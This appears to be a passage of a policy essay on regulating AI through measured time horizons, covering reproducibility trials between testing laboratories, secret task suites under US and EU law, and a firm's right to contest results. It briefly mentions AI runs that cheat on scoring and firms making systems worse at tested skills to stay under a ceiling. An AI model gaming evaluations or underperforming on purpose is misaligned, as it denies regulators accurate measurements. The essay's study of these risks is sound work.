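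Other groups' horizons can't show whether two testers would get the same number, because they come from different tasks. The WeirdML horizons, which rely on a language model's guesses at human times, were almost four times as long as METR's in February 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute has used its own tasks to estimate horizons for cybersecurity work. Naam calculated a 33-fold gap between extrapolated horizons and OpenAI's internal data, but this isn't a failed replication, because OpenAI was scoring work that its own staff had assigned.

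Government institutes have tested the same models together, though not for time horizons. An international network of AI safety institutes, launched in November 2024, began with a trial led by the US, the UK and Singapore on Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. Its third exercise, in July 2025, covered agents, with Singapore leading the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the UK leading those on cybersecurity. The participants said their main aim was to understand the methodological problems of testing agents, not to compare results or capabilities. That was a sensible first step, but a regulator can't use it to estimate how far apart two institutes' measurements of the same model's time horizon would be.

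### What a trial between laboratories would look like

Chemists and materials testers answer this question with a round-robin trial. An organiser sends identical samples to several laboratories, each laboratory measures them more than once with the same written method, and the organiser compares the results. The international standard ISO 5725 explains how to calculate repeatability, which is how closely one laboratory's repeated results agree, and reproducibility, which is how closely results from different laboratories agree.

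For AI, an open model is an almost ideal sample. Every laboratory can download exactly the same file and check that it has done so, whereas a chemical sample may change in the post. Suppose four laboratories each measure one open model twice on the same secret tasks, with these invented results:

| Laboratory | First horizon | Second horizon |
|---|---|---|
| A | 14.9 hours | 17.1 hours |
| B | 19.7 hours | 22.6 hours |
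| C | 12.1 hours | 13.9 hours |
| D | 18.4 hours | 16.0 hours |

The calculation uses log₂ hours, as before. The average variance within a laboratory, s_r², is 0.02. The variance between the laboratories' averages is 0.083, but part of that comes from variation within each laboratory, so the variance due to the laboratories themselves is:

s_L² = 0.083 − 0.02/2 = 0.073

The reproducibility variance is the sum of the two:

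s_R² = s_L² + s_r² = 0.093

ISO 5725 multiplies each standard deviation by 2.8 to get a limit, and the difference between two single results should fall within that limit 95% of the time. Here, two results from one laboratory should be within a factor of about 1.3 of each other, and two from different laboratories within a factor of about 1.8.

A regulator could use this to set a safety margin. If the threshold is 20 hours, a single result would have to be above about 28 hours for the regulator to be 95% confident that the average across laboratories would also be over the limit. Only one of the eight results in the example is over 20 hours, and it came from laboratory B, so a firm whose case happened to go to B would have good reason to complain. The margin covers only disagreement between testers, not errors in the human times or the choice of tasks.

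Four laboratories are too few to estimate these variances well, and trials under ISO 5725 commonly use eight or more. Fewer than eight organisations may be able to run month-long agent tasks. The custodian could partly make up for this by having each laboratory measure several open models of different strengths, which would show whether laboratory B's results are consistently high or were high by chance.

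It could also test one stage at a time, which would be cheaper than repeating everything. If every laboratory reviewed the same thousand transcripts for cheating, the results would isolate differences in that review without any new runs. If they all ran the same model and scaffold, the results would isolate differences caused by hosting and restarts. A full trial, in which each laboratory chooses its own scaffold, would then show how much that choice adds to the variation. Each laboratory would see the tasks, so the custodian should use ones it is about to retire.

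Once the method is stable, a government can require testers to be accredited. An accreditation body would assess them against ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories. It checks that a laboratory is impartial and has competent staff, validated methods, records of its work and a sound estimate of its measurement error. In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs an accreditation programme that already covers laboratories testing voting machines and cryptographic products.

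Accredited laboratories also have to show that their results stay valid, usually by taking part in regular comparisons. The organiser gives each laboratory a score, z, equal to the difference between its result and the accepted value, divided by the expected standard deviation. A score from −2 to 2 is satisfactory, and one above 3 or below −3 requires action. If the accepted horizon of a reference model were 16.6 hours and the expected standard deviation 0.3 on the log₂ scale, a laboratory that reported 33 hours would score 3.3. It would have to find out why before it measured another firm's system.

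In January 2026 NIST published draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations of language models, which covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. A separate NIST report that year distinguished a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The same distinction applies between two testers using one suite and two testers using different suites. Both documents are voluntary, and neither is specific enough to bind a time-horizon test, so a regulator would first have to turn them into a detailed method. If that method leaves the choice of scaffold open, an assessor can check whether a laboratory followed the written procedure, but not whether it chose a sensible scaffold.

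In the example, laboratory C could be fully accredited and still report horizons about 40% shorter than laboratory B's. If firms could choose their own tester, every firm near the ceiling would go to C. The custodian should therefore assign the laboratory at random, and send any result close to the threshold to a second laboratory before the regulator acts on it.

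## Can a law rest on a task suite that the public cannot read?

Once a regulator acts on a result, the firm can object that nobody outside the custodian's office can read the law it has supposedly broken. Courts in the US and Europe are hostile to secret law, meaning rules that bind people who cannot find out what the rules say. They are more willing to let officials keep secret how they check compliance with a public rule. Tax authorities, for example, don't publish the formulas they use to pick returns for audit.

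How the legislature writes the law largely determines whether a secret task suite counts as a rule or as a way of checking. A court would probably accept secret tasks if the law included a detailed public specification and a firm's duties began only when it received its official result. The legal risk is greater in the EU than in the US.

### Are the tasks part of the rule?

A firm's lawyers would first question the word "hours", because a time horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it. Speed doesn't depend on the police radar gun, so a driver knows what 70 miles an hour means without seeing the gun. Whoever picks the tasks for a time horizon helps to decide what the law forbids. For example, METR's change of suite in January 2026 would have put GPT-5 over a three-hour limit without any change to the law or the model.

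The regulator's lawyers would reply that an hour of skilled work is a real quantity too, and that the law only has to specify the work, from which the tasks are a sample. A food inspector doesn't announce which bottles of milk he will test, and his choice isn't a secret law, because any fair sample should lead to the same conclusion about the milk.

That defence works only if a different sample of tasks would give the same answer, and a custodian can estimate how often it would. On the earlier assumptions, the result from a single 60-task form would typically differ by about 29% from the average over all the forms the custodian could have built. With a 20-hour threshold, a system that averages 16 hours over all those forms would exceed the limit on about one form in five, so the hidden choice of tasks, as well as the text of the law, would affect its legal status.

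A safety margin removes most of this problem. If the regulator acts only on results above about 30 hours, a system that averages exactly 20 hours has about a 5% chance of failing. But the regulator would clear about three quarters of the systems that average 25 hours, and the legislature would have to accept that or pay for more tasks. The margin also would not stop a custodian from reading a vague specification differently from one year to the next.

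The legislature can also forbid firms to release a system until the custodian has measured it and reported a horizon of no more than, say, 20 hours. A firm then always knows that it must submit the system and wait for the result. If the law only forbade releasing systems with a horizon above 20 hours, a firm could break it without any means of knowing. Drug companies already work under an approval rule. They spend years on a drug without knowing whether the regulator will approve it, but they know that selling it without approval is illegal.

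This wording doesn't work for a ban on building a system, because the firm has already built the system before anyone can measure it. The law could instead require measurements at set points during training and forbid further training once a result exceeds the limit.

### How much do ordinary exams help?

It is already normal for someone's livelihood to depend on a secret test. Doctors must pass an exam to practise, and the exam board keeps the questions secret, even though the pass mark has no meaning apart from them. The driving test is a looser parallel. Learners can read the traffic rules and the list of skills that the examiner will check, but can't find out in advance which questions will come up, and few people would call this secret law.

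But exam candidates see the questions on the day and can complain about an absurd one, whereas a firm whose model runs on the custodian's computers may never see a task. Medical exams also draw on knowledge that medical schools teach and doctors broadly agree on. There is no agreed syllabus for 20 hours of software work, so the specification has to supply one.

Exam candidates and AI firms also have different incentives. If candidates complain that an exam is unpredictable, the board can tell them more about its content, and they will study harder. A firm under a ceiling could use the same information to make its system worse at the skills being tested. A failed candidate can usually try again, whereas a firm may lose a product it already sells. US courts generally require more careful procedures before the government takes something away than before it refuses a request.

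Exam candidates also know that many others are sitting the same paper. If the custodian tracks task exposure separately for each firm, as it should, two rivals may face different tasks in the same month. A firm that fails will ask why its competitor had different tasks, so the custodian needs published evidence that the task sets are equivalent.

### What US law requires an agency to publish

Under 5 U.S.C. 552(a)(1), a federal agency must publish its general rules, and every amendment to them, in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. An agency can't enforce an unpublished rule against someone unless that person had "actual and timely notice" (the wording on LSU Law's website) of its terms. If the tasks are part of the rule, the agency couldn't enforce it while keeping them secret. Giving a firm actual notice wouldn't solve this, because the custodian would have to show the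 firm the tasks before measuring its system.

The same provision requires agencies to publish "instructions as to the scope and contents of all papers, reports, or examinations". Congress wasn't thinking of AI tests, and the phrase may cover only more ordinary exams. But it fits well with the usual solution, which is to give the public a description of the exam and not the questions.

An agency can give a technical document the force of law without printing it in full, by naming it in a rule. This is called incorporation by reference, and the Director of the Federal Register must approve it. The Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (2018) sets out the conditions, which are in part 51 of title 1 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The material must be published, "reasonably available" to the people it affects, and usable by them. The agency must file a copy with the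 Office and tell readers where they can get one.

Secret tasks can't meet any of these conditions. No reasonable reading of "reasonably available" covers a document that the agency refuses to show anyone. The phrase does leave some room for argument, because the 2018 text doesn't define it. People had petitioned for a definition, but a rule change described in the Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (2014) instead required agencies to summarise the material and explain how they had made it available.

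A regulator could incorporate the specification by reference, but under part 51 the law adopts only the edition that the Director approved. Later revisions don't count until the agency publishes a notice and amends the Code. The Director also assumes that an agency's own publications are unsuitable for incorporation, so a regulator that writes its own specification should print it in the Code, where the public can also find it most easily.

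The limit to one edition matters a lot if the regulator adopts a specification from an outside body such as METR. The U.S. Copyright Office's *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) summarises a case about ten technical standards from the standards organisation ASTM that a 2018 model building code refers to. ASTM had since updated nine of them. Builders can work with slightly old standards. But METR replaced its first suite after ten months, and a law that had adopted the first suite's description would still have been tied to that description.

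### Who may copy a standard that has become law?

The ASTM dispute also bears on leaks. In an earlier case, *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org*, standards organisations sued a nonprofit for posting their standards online for free. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the nonprofit, holding that copyright law's fair use exception protects non-commercial publication of standards that have become part of the law, according to the Reporters Committee's *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc*.

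On 7 April 2026 the Third Circuit went further, refusing to order UpCodes, a company that posts building codes for profit, to take down ASTM's standards while the lawsuit continued. According to LawNext's *Third Circuit Rules That UpCodes Publication of Incorporated Building Standards* (2026), the judges reasoned that ASTM publishes standards to tell industry about current best practice, while UpCodes publishes the older versions to tell people what the law is. The ruling is preliminary, and the judges decided only that UpCodes would probably win.

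Neither court made ASTM hand over anything secret, because ASTM already sells its standards. But exam boards have used copyright against people who copied their questions, as ETS did against Kaplan and ABIM did against doctors. If a court decided that the tasks were law, someone who posted leaked tasks could claim to be telling the public what the law is. That claim might well fail because the tasks were never published, and the custodian could still sue a contractor who broke a confidentiality agreement. Even so, the risk is a good reason to say in the statute that the tasks are not part of the rule. Congress should also exempt them from the Freedom of Information Act, so that a rival can't obtain them with a records request.

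### The airport rule that nobody could read

US courts also require fair notice, meaning that people must have a reasonable chance to learn what the law forbids before the government penalises them. The most useful case is the Ninth Circuit's *Gilmore v. Gonzales* (2006), because the government was enforcing a rule whose text it refused to disclose.

On 4 July 2002 John Gilmore tried to fly from Oakland to Baltimore without showing identification. Airline staff told him that he could fly if he accepted a closer search, and he refused that too. He then tried another airline at San Francisco, with the same result. A security employee there told him that the policy came from government directives that the employee couldn't disclose. The employee said the directives changed as often as weekly and differed between airports. Gilmore sued, arguing that the government had penalised him under a law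 he had never seen.

The judges read the directive under seal, without showing it to Gilmore, and ruled against him. They held that he had enough notice because staff had told him about the policy and how to comply with it. He couldn't board, but he faced no criminal penalty. The directive also gave airline staff clear instructions and applied to every passenger, so the judges saw little danger of arbitrary enforcement.

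A regulator could rely on this case only if it writes the law carefully. Gilmore could comply by taking out his driving licence. A firm that is told only to keep its system's time horizon under 20 hours has no equally simple way to comply, so it has a much better complaint than he did. A firm that is told to submit its system and wait for the result is in roughly Gilmore's position. Criminal penalties for exceeding the limit would weaken the comparison, since the judges distinguished *Kolender v. Lawson*, an earlier Supreme Court case, partly because it concerned a criminal statute. Criminal penalties for releasing a system without a measurement would be much safer, because that rule is entirely public.

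*Gilmore* is also a fairly weak precedent for so important a law. It came from one appeals court and concerned airport security, where judges tend to defer to the government. Gilmore could still travel without flying, while a firm could lose its main product. His lawyers told the Supreme Court, in a brief hosted by the campaign site Papers, Please, that hearing about a rule from airline staff is no substitute for reading it. The Court declined to take the case, so it did not decide who was right. A published specification would answer most of the lawyers' argument, because the firm could read the rule itself and would be missing only the tasks.

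### Tennis racquets and cigarettes

European law is stricter about publication. In the leading case, security staff at Vienna airport stopped Gottfried Heinrich on 25 September 2005 because he had tennis racquets in his cabin baggage. The EU's published regulation on aviation security banned "bludgeons", with baseball clubs as an example. The Commission had since added more detailed rules in a secret annex, and the Austrian authorities believed this annex banned racquets.

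In *Gottfried Heinrich* (2009), the Court of Justice of the European Communities held that the unpublished annex couldn't bind individuals. People must be able to find out exactly what their obligations are, and an EU regulation has no legal effect until it appears in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. The court also refused to keep the annex in force while the Commission fixed it. An AI regulator that lost a similar case could immediately lose its power to enforce the limit.

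A firm would probably quote Eleanor Sharpston, the Advocate General who advised the judges. According to the summary *Advocaat-Generaal Sharpston*, she regarded an annex as an integral part of a law, because legislators could otherwise avoid publication by putting the substance in an unpublished annex. A specification that said only "software tasks of the custodian's choosing" would avoid publication in much the same way, with the tasks as the annex.

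Yet the regulation in *Heinrich* gives some support to secret tests. It let the Commission keep three kinds of measure secret, including "performance criteria and acceptance tests for equipment" such as baggage scanners. The Commission lost partly because a list of banned objects didn't belong to any of the three. Nobody had challenged the secrecy of the equipment tests, so the judges didn't approve it, and they left open whether the duty to publish has any exceptions. Still, an EU law on time horizons should follow that model and name the tasks as secret in the main legislation, rather than leave the Commission to add the secrecy later by itself.

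Two more recent judgments are closer to the case of time horizons, because they concern a legal limit that depends on a method of measurement. An EU directive caps the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide from cigarettes and requires laboratories to measure them by methods from ISO, the international standards body. ISO sells its standards, and the EU hadn't published them. A Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking said the methods understated emissions, because smokers cover part of the filter.

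In *Filter cigarettes* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a law may refer to an unpublished standard if the reference is clear, precise and predictable in its effect. The standards bound the cigarette makers because the makers could get them from national standards bodies, but they didn't bind the general public. In April 2026, the Court added in *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* that outsiders such as the foundation must be able to check whether cigarettes comply, so access to the standards must be "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory". The foundation had read the standards, so it couldn't insist on a different method.

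If the tasks count as part of the measurement method, these rulings leave a secret suite open to serious legal challenge. A firm without access to the tasks could argue that the method doesn't bind it, and campaigners could demand to read them. If the published specification is the whole method, the rulings help the regulator, because a firm that had read the specification couldn't avoid a bad result by proposing a more favorable curve or a different group of baseliners.

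Outsiders would still find it hard to repeat the regulator's measurements. Anyone who has the ISO standards and a laboratory can buy a packet of cigarettes and repeat the measurement. Someone who has only the specification of a task suite would have to build a new suite, which would cost about $10 million for month-long tasks, so it is hard to call that access "effective". The custodian could reduce the problem by publishing each retired form with its results, so that outsiders could repeat old measurements on any system still available. Judges might think that a check a year late is better than none, but the 2026 judgment doesn't say so.

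### Standards that firms don't have to follow

The EU's own Public.Resource.Org case, C-588/21 P, could make disclosure claims easier still. The American nonprofit and an Irish one, Right to Know, had asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety. Standards bodies write these at the Commission's request. Following one is usually voluntary, but a firm that does so gets a legal presumption that its product meets EU requirements. The Commission refused access to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the standards were part of EU law and that the public interest in reading them outweighed those interests.

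Making the test optional might not solve the publication problem. A legislature could, for example, let a firm either submit to the custodian's measurement or prove by other means that its system was safe. After the 2024 judgment, the optional test might still count as part of the law if a good result gave the firm a legal advantage.

Lawyers disagree about how far the judgment goes. Verfassungsblog's *The Fall of The Great Paywall for EU Harmonised Standards* (2024) argues that EU institutions must publish the standards without waiting for requests, but concedes that the ruling's scope is ambiguous. CEN and CENELEC (2026), two of the bodies that write the standards, stress that the judges in the cigarette case did not change copyright protection. Practice has changed slowly. ILPLab's *Report on opening technical standards and copyright* found that most harmonised standards in the Netherlands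 remained behind paywalls or available only for inspection on site.

A toy maker needs the safety standard to design a compliant toy, and a parent can use it to learn what "safe" means. Nobody needs to read a suite's tasks for either purpose if its specification is good. EU law on access to documents also lets institutions refuse requests that would undermine inspections and audits, unless the public interest in disclosure is stronger. That exception fits tasks much better than standards. An EU suite would probably survive a court challenge, but the regulator would have to persuade the judges that the tasks were evidence.

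### How detailed must the specification be?

The specification should be detailed enough for a competent stranger to build another form that gives nearly the same results. A list of the kinds of work doesn't meet this test. Take the earlier example of a system that passes 70% of 8-hour optimisation tasks but only 40% of 8-hour debugging tasks. Its horizon on a form made only of 8-hour tasks depends on how much the specification fixes about the mix:

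| What the specification fixes | Possible measured horizon |
|---|---|
| The form contains optimisation, debugging or both | 5 to 21 hours |
| Each kind makes up 20% to 80% of the tasks | 6.6 to 15.6 hours |
| Each kind makes up 45% to 55% of the tasks | 9.4 to 10.8 hours |

With the first specification and a 10-hour threshold, the custodian could choose whether the system was legal, while the third specification leaves it very little to decide. The ranges also have to apply separately to tasks of different lengths, or the custodian could put all the optimisation tasks near the threshold and still have the right total.

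Publishing the kinds of work in the suite and ranges for their mix carries more risk of cheating than publishing the kinds alone. But the ranges reveal much less than the tasks would, and the gain in fairness is worth the risk.

The specification also needs to define the reference person and state the success rate, the scale on which the law counts hours, and the rules for scaffolds, restarts, cheating and failed human attempts. It should include a few retired tasks of each kind with their scoring programs, because "debugging in unfamiliar code" can mean many things without examples. A new custodian would have no retired tasks, so it would have to write some for publication. Forty or fifty pages would probably be enough for the whole specification.

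Before the first measurement, the regulator could test the specification by paying two teams to independently build small versions of the suite from it, then running the same open models on both. If the results differed by much more than chance would explain, the specification would be too vague, and it would be better for the regulator to find this out before a firm's lawyers did. The test wouldn't be cheap, but the teams could limit the cost by using tasks of a few hours and keeping the good ones for later use.

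### Can the custodian change forms without a new rule?

If the specification is the rule and each form is a sample from it, the custodian can replace a form without new rulemaking, just as an exam board can set a new paper each year. Changing the specification changes the law, so a US agency would normally have to publish a proposal, take comments and publish the final amendment, which often takes a year or more. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, horizons grow tenfold in that time.

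It would be reasonable to require the regulator to amend the specification only when the new form is too different from the old one for the custodian to equate them. If the forms can be equated, a court should have little trouble treating them as versions of one test. METR's move to longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026 would have needed an amendment, though a law with a fixed threshold would rarely need one.

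The custodian shouldn't be the only judge of whether a new form follows the specification. Before using it, the custodian could publish the number of tasks of each kind and length, the times humans took to complete them, and the results of several open models on both the old and new forms. Firms could then have 30 days to object. Publishing these figures would also give rivals that face different tasks some evidence of equal treatment, without showing them any tasks. The model results would have to be summaries, since a firm that knew which tasks each open model had failed could guess a good deal about the tasks.

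Corrections are harder to classify. A regulator should not have to wait a year to fix an error like the one METR found in its curve fitting. But if the specification made a particular program the law, any bug in that program would be part of the law too, and fixing it would require an amendment. The specification should therefore define the calculation mathematically and treat the program as an implementation of it. The custodian could then correct a program that departed from the published formula without an amendment, but would need one to adopt a better formula.

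## What may a firm demand to see when it contests its result?

A regulator can answer the complaint that secret tasks amount to secret law by arguing that the tasks are only evidence of whether a system complies with the law. But people usually have a right to see the evidence against them, so this argument strengthens a firm's case for disclosure. A firm that has lost a product over its result will ask for the tasks, the scoring programs, the human completion times and the record of every run.

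In the US, the firm would rely mainly on due process, the constitutional rule that the government can't take away someone's liberty or property without a fair procedure. US courts have allowed some tests to stay secret and rejected some secret scores, depending mostly on whether anyone outside the body that ran the test could check the result. Under these precedents, a firm could probably see nearly everything except the tasks, and could insist that someone independent examine those.

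### What a US court would weigh

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge received disability benefits until a state agency concluded, from reports by his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, that he was no longer disabled. He could have a hearing only after the payments had stopped, so he sued to get one first. The Court ruled against him and told courts to weigh three factors: the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake (including how much extra procedure would reduce it), and the government's interest, including the cost of that extra procedure.

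Eldridge lost partly because the agency could repay him later if it had made a mistake, and partly because such decisions usually rest on routine medical reports. Claimants could also see everything the agency relied on, and reply to it, before their payments stopped. A regulator can therefore cite *Mathews* to argue that it need not hold a full hearing before every ban, but not to justify relying on evidence that the firm never sees.

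The firm must first show that it has an interest the Constitution protects. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Supreme Court held that people have a property interest in a government benefit only if the rules entitle them to it. A statute under which the regulator "shall" clear any system with a horizon below 20 hours creates such an entitlement, but one under which it "may" do so probably doesn't. Under either wording, a firm has a much stronger claim if the regulator orders it to withdraw a system already on sale.

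The firm's private interest is stronger than Eldridge's in one respect, because a firm that wins its appeal usually can't recover its lost sales from the federal government. Delay is also unusually harmful because systems improve so fast that, after a six-month appeal, the firm may win the right to sell a system that few customers still want. But most large developers can keep selling their previous model, and judges are likely to worry less about a company's profits than about a person's income.

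The government's interest is partly safety, since a court won't want to put a dangerous system on the market over a procedural fault. The government also has an interest in not having to replace the tasks. If the custodian shows a firm a whole form of month-long tasks, building another for that firm's next system costs roughly $10 million and takes many months.

The strength of this argument depends on where the model ran during the test. If it ran on the firm's own computers, the custodian should already assume that the firm has the tasks, so refusing to show them in court protects little apart from the scoring programs. If it ran on the custodian's machines, the tasks are still secret and the argument is strong. Secure testing therefore prevents leaks and gives the custodian a better reason to withhold the tasks in a lawsuit.

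### How often are hidden answer keys wrong?

A firm's best evidence under the *Mathews* test concerns the risk of error. When METR rebuilt its suite in January 2026, it removed or redefined nearly a third of the original tasks, after publishing results based on them for ten months. Not all of these tasks had produced wrong results.

An answer key can be wrong even when every question has one definite answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. Several answers first marked wrong turned out to be right, because the model had found mistakes in the human solutions. As systems overtake the people who write the tests, their answers may become the best available check on the key, but that helps only if the custodian investigates disputed answers.

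However, due process protects a firm only from errors that hurt it. Under a ceiling, an answer key that rejects correct answers shortens the system's measured horizon and helps the firm, so the errors that Chandra and colleagues found would not have led to a wrongful ban. The harmful errors are scoring programs that accept bad work and overestimates of how long tasks take humans. If a system has a true horizon of 16 hours, the slope is the usual b = 0.6, and one task in ten accepts any answer, the measured horizon would be about 21 hours, above a 20-hour limit.

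The value of showing the firm the tasks depends on how far over the limit its system is. Suppose a form has 60 tasks about as long as the system's measured horizon, so the system passed 30 of them. The table shows how many of those passes would have to be mistakes to bring the horizon below 20 hours.

| Measured horizon | Mistaken passes needed |
|---|---|
| 21.5 hours | 1 |
| 30 hours | 6 |
| 40 hours | 9 |
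| 80 hours | 17 |

One bad task could therefore decide the case of a firm at 21.5 hours, while a firm at 80 hours would have to discredit more than half of its system's passes. If the regulator acts only on results above 30 hours, any firm it acts against would need to find at least six mistakes among 30 passes. Mistakes in a fifth of the passes are plausible, since OpenAI found faults in about 30% of the tasks in one public benchmark, though faults that cause good work to be rejected wouldn't help the firm. A court could reasonably ask for more checking near the threshold than far above it.

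### Scores that nobody could check

The best American precedent for the firm involves Houston schoolteachers. Their district rated them with EVAAS, a program that estimated each teacher's contribution to pupils' progress from their test results. SAS, the company that owned the program, treated its code as a trade secret. The district aimed to remove 85% of the teachers whom the program rated ineffective.

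In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), federal magistrate judge Stephen Smith let the teachers' due-process claim go to trial. The district conceded that it couldn't verify or replicate the teachers' scores. It also didn't correct mistakes promptly, because each score depended on the others and fixing one meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which would cost money and might change other teachers' ratings. Smith reasoned that a score could be wrong because of anything from a data-entry mistake to faulty code, and that a teacher had no meaningful way to find out.

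Smith wrote that the proper remedy was to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets intact, and he did not order SAS to reveal its program. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify. An AI regulator could likewise be allowed to keep its tasks secret but lose the power to act on the result.

This was a pretrial ruling by one judge, so other courts don't have to follow it. Smith also rejected the teachers' argument that the scores were too unreliable for any rational employer to use, so the case is about whether a score can be checked, not how reliable it must be. A time horizon is easier to check than an EVAAS score if the custodian publishes the formula. But one broken task affects every firm's result, just as one teacher's data affected scores across the district. The custodian can avoid Houston's mistake by recalculating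 all the results whenever it corrects a task.

Smith drew on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982). The agency had dismissed air traffic controllers after laboratory tests found cocaine in their urine, but the laboratory had destroyed the samples, so the controllers couldn't have them tested again. A federal appeals court held that this denied them due process. A custodian would do the equivalent by deleting the transcripts, or the only stored copy of the measured system, before the firm's time to appeal had run out.

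A firm can also cite *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), in which the government had a much stronger reason for secrecy. Ralls, owned by two Chinese nationals, had bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon, in and near restricted Navy airspace. The committee, which reviews foreign investments for security risks, objected, and in September 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the projects. Ralls had answered the committee's questions and given a presentation, but no one had told the company what the evidence against it was.

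The federal appeals court in Washington applied the *Mathews* test and ruled for Ralls. It held that the government had to give Ralls notice, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it, even in a national security case. The government could withhold classified evidence.

Tasks aren't classified just because a regulator keeps them secret, so *Ralls* supports the firm unless the custodian finds another reason to withhold them. Congress could have the tasks classified, which would be sensible for some hacking tasks. For ordinary software tasks, it would look like an attempt to avoid disclosure, and the custodian would need baseliners with security clearances. *Ralls* gives the firm a stronger claim to the rest of the evidence, including the human times, the outcome of each run, and the reviewers' reasons for deciding whether a run involved cheating.

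### Questions that the Supreme Court protected

The custodian's best precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Detroit Edison Co. v. NLRB* (1979). Detroit Edison, an electricity company, had rejected some employees for job openings because of their scores on psychological aptitude tests, and their union challenged the decision. The company gave the union some information but withheld the questions and answer sheets, because a leak would spoil the tests for future use. It offered to give them to an industrial psychologist chosen by the union. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces federal labour law, turned down that arrangement and ordered the company to give the material directly to the union, which would have to keep it from employees likely to take the tests.

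The Supreme Court overturned the order, by five votes to four on the questions and answer sheets. The majority doubted that a court could punish the union for breaking the restrictions, since the union hadn't been a party to the enforcement case. The union also couldn't be held accountable for an accidental leak, which was the most realistic danger.

An AI developer is a riskier recipient than the union was. The union represented people who might take the tests, while the developer trains the system that will take the next test. Under a ceiling, the developer also has a reason to misuse what it learns. A custodian could fairly argue that if the Court wouldn't trust the union with the questions, it shouldn't trust the developer with them either.

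But *Detroit Edison* concerned labour law and a private employer's test, not a government ban, so the due-process argument didn't arise. The company had offered to let an outside expert chosen by the other side see everything. The majority objected that the Board's remedy harmed test secrecy unnecessarily, and that objection is much easier to make when a safer way of checking is available. A custodian that let no outsider see its tasks would be asking for more secrecy than Detroit Edison did.

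### New York's truth-in-testing law

In the same year as *Detroit Edison*, New York passed a truth-in-testing law for the standardised tests used in college and graduate school admissions. Testing companies had to file the questions and correct answers with the state soon after reporting the scores. Candidates could ask for the questions, their own answers and the answer key.

Disclosure soon exposed a mistake in the PSAT, a practice version of the SAT. In 1981, after the College Board had begun returning questions to candidates, a Florida high-school student named Daniel Lowen challenged a question that asked how many faces a solid would have if a four-faced pyramid were joined to a five-faced one along matching triangles. The answer key gave seven, because joining them hides two of the nine faces. Lowen's answer of five was correct because two pairs of neighbouring triangles lie in the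 same plane and merge into single faces. The testers raised about 240,000 scores. Professional test writers had missed the error, and knowing the scoring formula would not have revealed it.

The Association of American Medical Colleges, which owns the medical school admission test, sued New York in 1979, arguing that the state's disclosure law violated its copyright. A federal judge blocked the law for that test in 1980 and ruled for the association in 1990. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 1991 because the answer depended on disputed facts, including how much disclosure would harm the test. Copyright would be a much weaker obstacle to a law on AI tasks. Federal employees' work has no copyright in the US, and a legislature that sets up a custodian can settle by contract who owns the tasks outsiders write.

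Cost is a better objection to a truth-in-testing law for AI. An exam board can spread the cost of a new version of a test over thousands of candidates. If a custodian had to publish every task after one use, it would need a new set of tasks for each system it measured. It may be able to afford that for a few frontier models a year, but it would not have time to build the sets.

### The banks and the Federal Reserve

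The closest regulatory parallel is the stress test that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, runs on large banks. The Fed imagines a severe recession and projects each bank's income and losses over nine quarters with 21 linked models. Since 2020 the result has set a binding requirement, the stress capital buffer. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) gives the calculation:

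buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest projected capital ratio + four quarters of planned dividends

Each term is a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans and investments count for more. A bank whose capital starts at 13%, falls to 10% in the imagined recession and that plans dividends worth 0.6% gets a buffer of 3.6%. If it has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, the buffer is $36 billion of capital. A modelling error of a tenth of a percentage point would raise or lower the buffer by $1 billion.

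The Fed announced the test's final scenario by 15 February each year, and from 2019 it published some information about the structure of its models and a list of their main variables. But the banks couldn't comment on a scenario before it became final, and they didn't have the equations and coefficients they needed to reproduce their own results.

Michael Barr, a Fed governor who used to oversee its bank supervision, has been the main defender of keeping the models secret. *Fed’s Stress-Test Transparency Proposals Seen as ‘Step in the Right Direction’* (Hintze, 2026) quotes him comparing full disclosure to "handing out the questions to the test in advance". In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), he predicted that banks would shift into assets whose risks the models understate, and would use hedges that look good in the test but wouldn't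 last in a crisis. He also feared that banks would crowd into the same favoured assets, and would neglect their own risk models and rely on the Fed's instead.

On 23 December 2024 the Fed announced that it would seek public comment on its stress-test models and scenarios. Bank and business groups still sued the next day. According to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*, they claimed that keeping the models and scenarios secret violated the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how federal agencies make rules. *Fed agrees to unveil stress-test models in transparency U-turn* reports that in May 2025 the two sides agreed to pause the case and the Fed promised to disclose the models by 30 September.

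With its proposals of 24 October 2025, the Fed published the equations, variables and coefficients of its stress-test models, along with their limitations and the alternatives it had considered. It proposed to do this every year, to take comments on the scenarios and on material changes to the models, and to answer substantive comments before making those changes. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, called the proposals a step towards due process and complained about "the absence of any meaningful appeals process" (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). Banks could ask the Fed to reconsider a buffer, and Goldman Sachs won a reduction from 6.4% to 6.2% in August 2024, but banks had little chance of finding mistakes in models they couldn't see.

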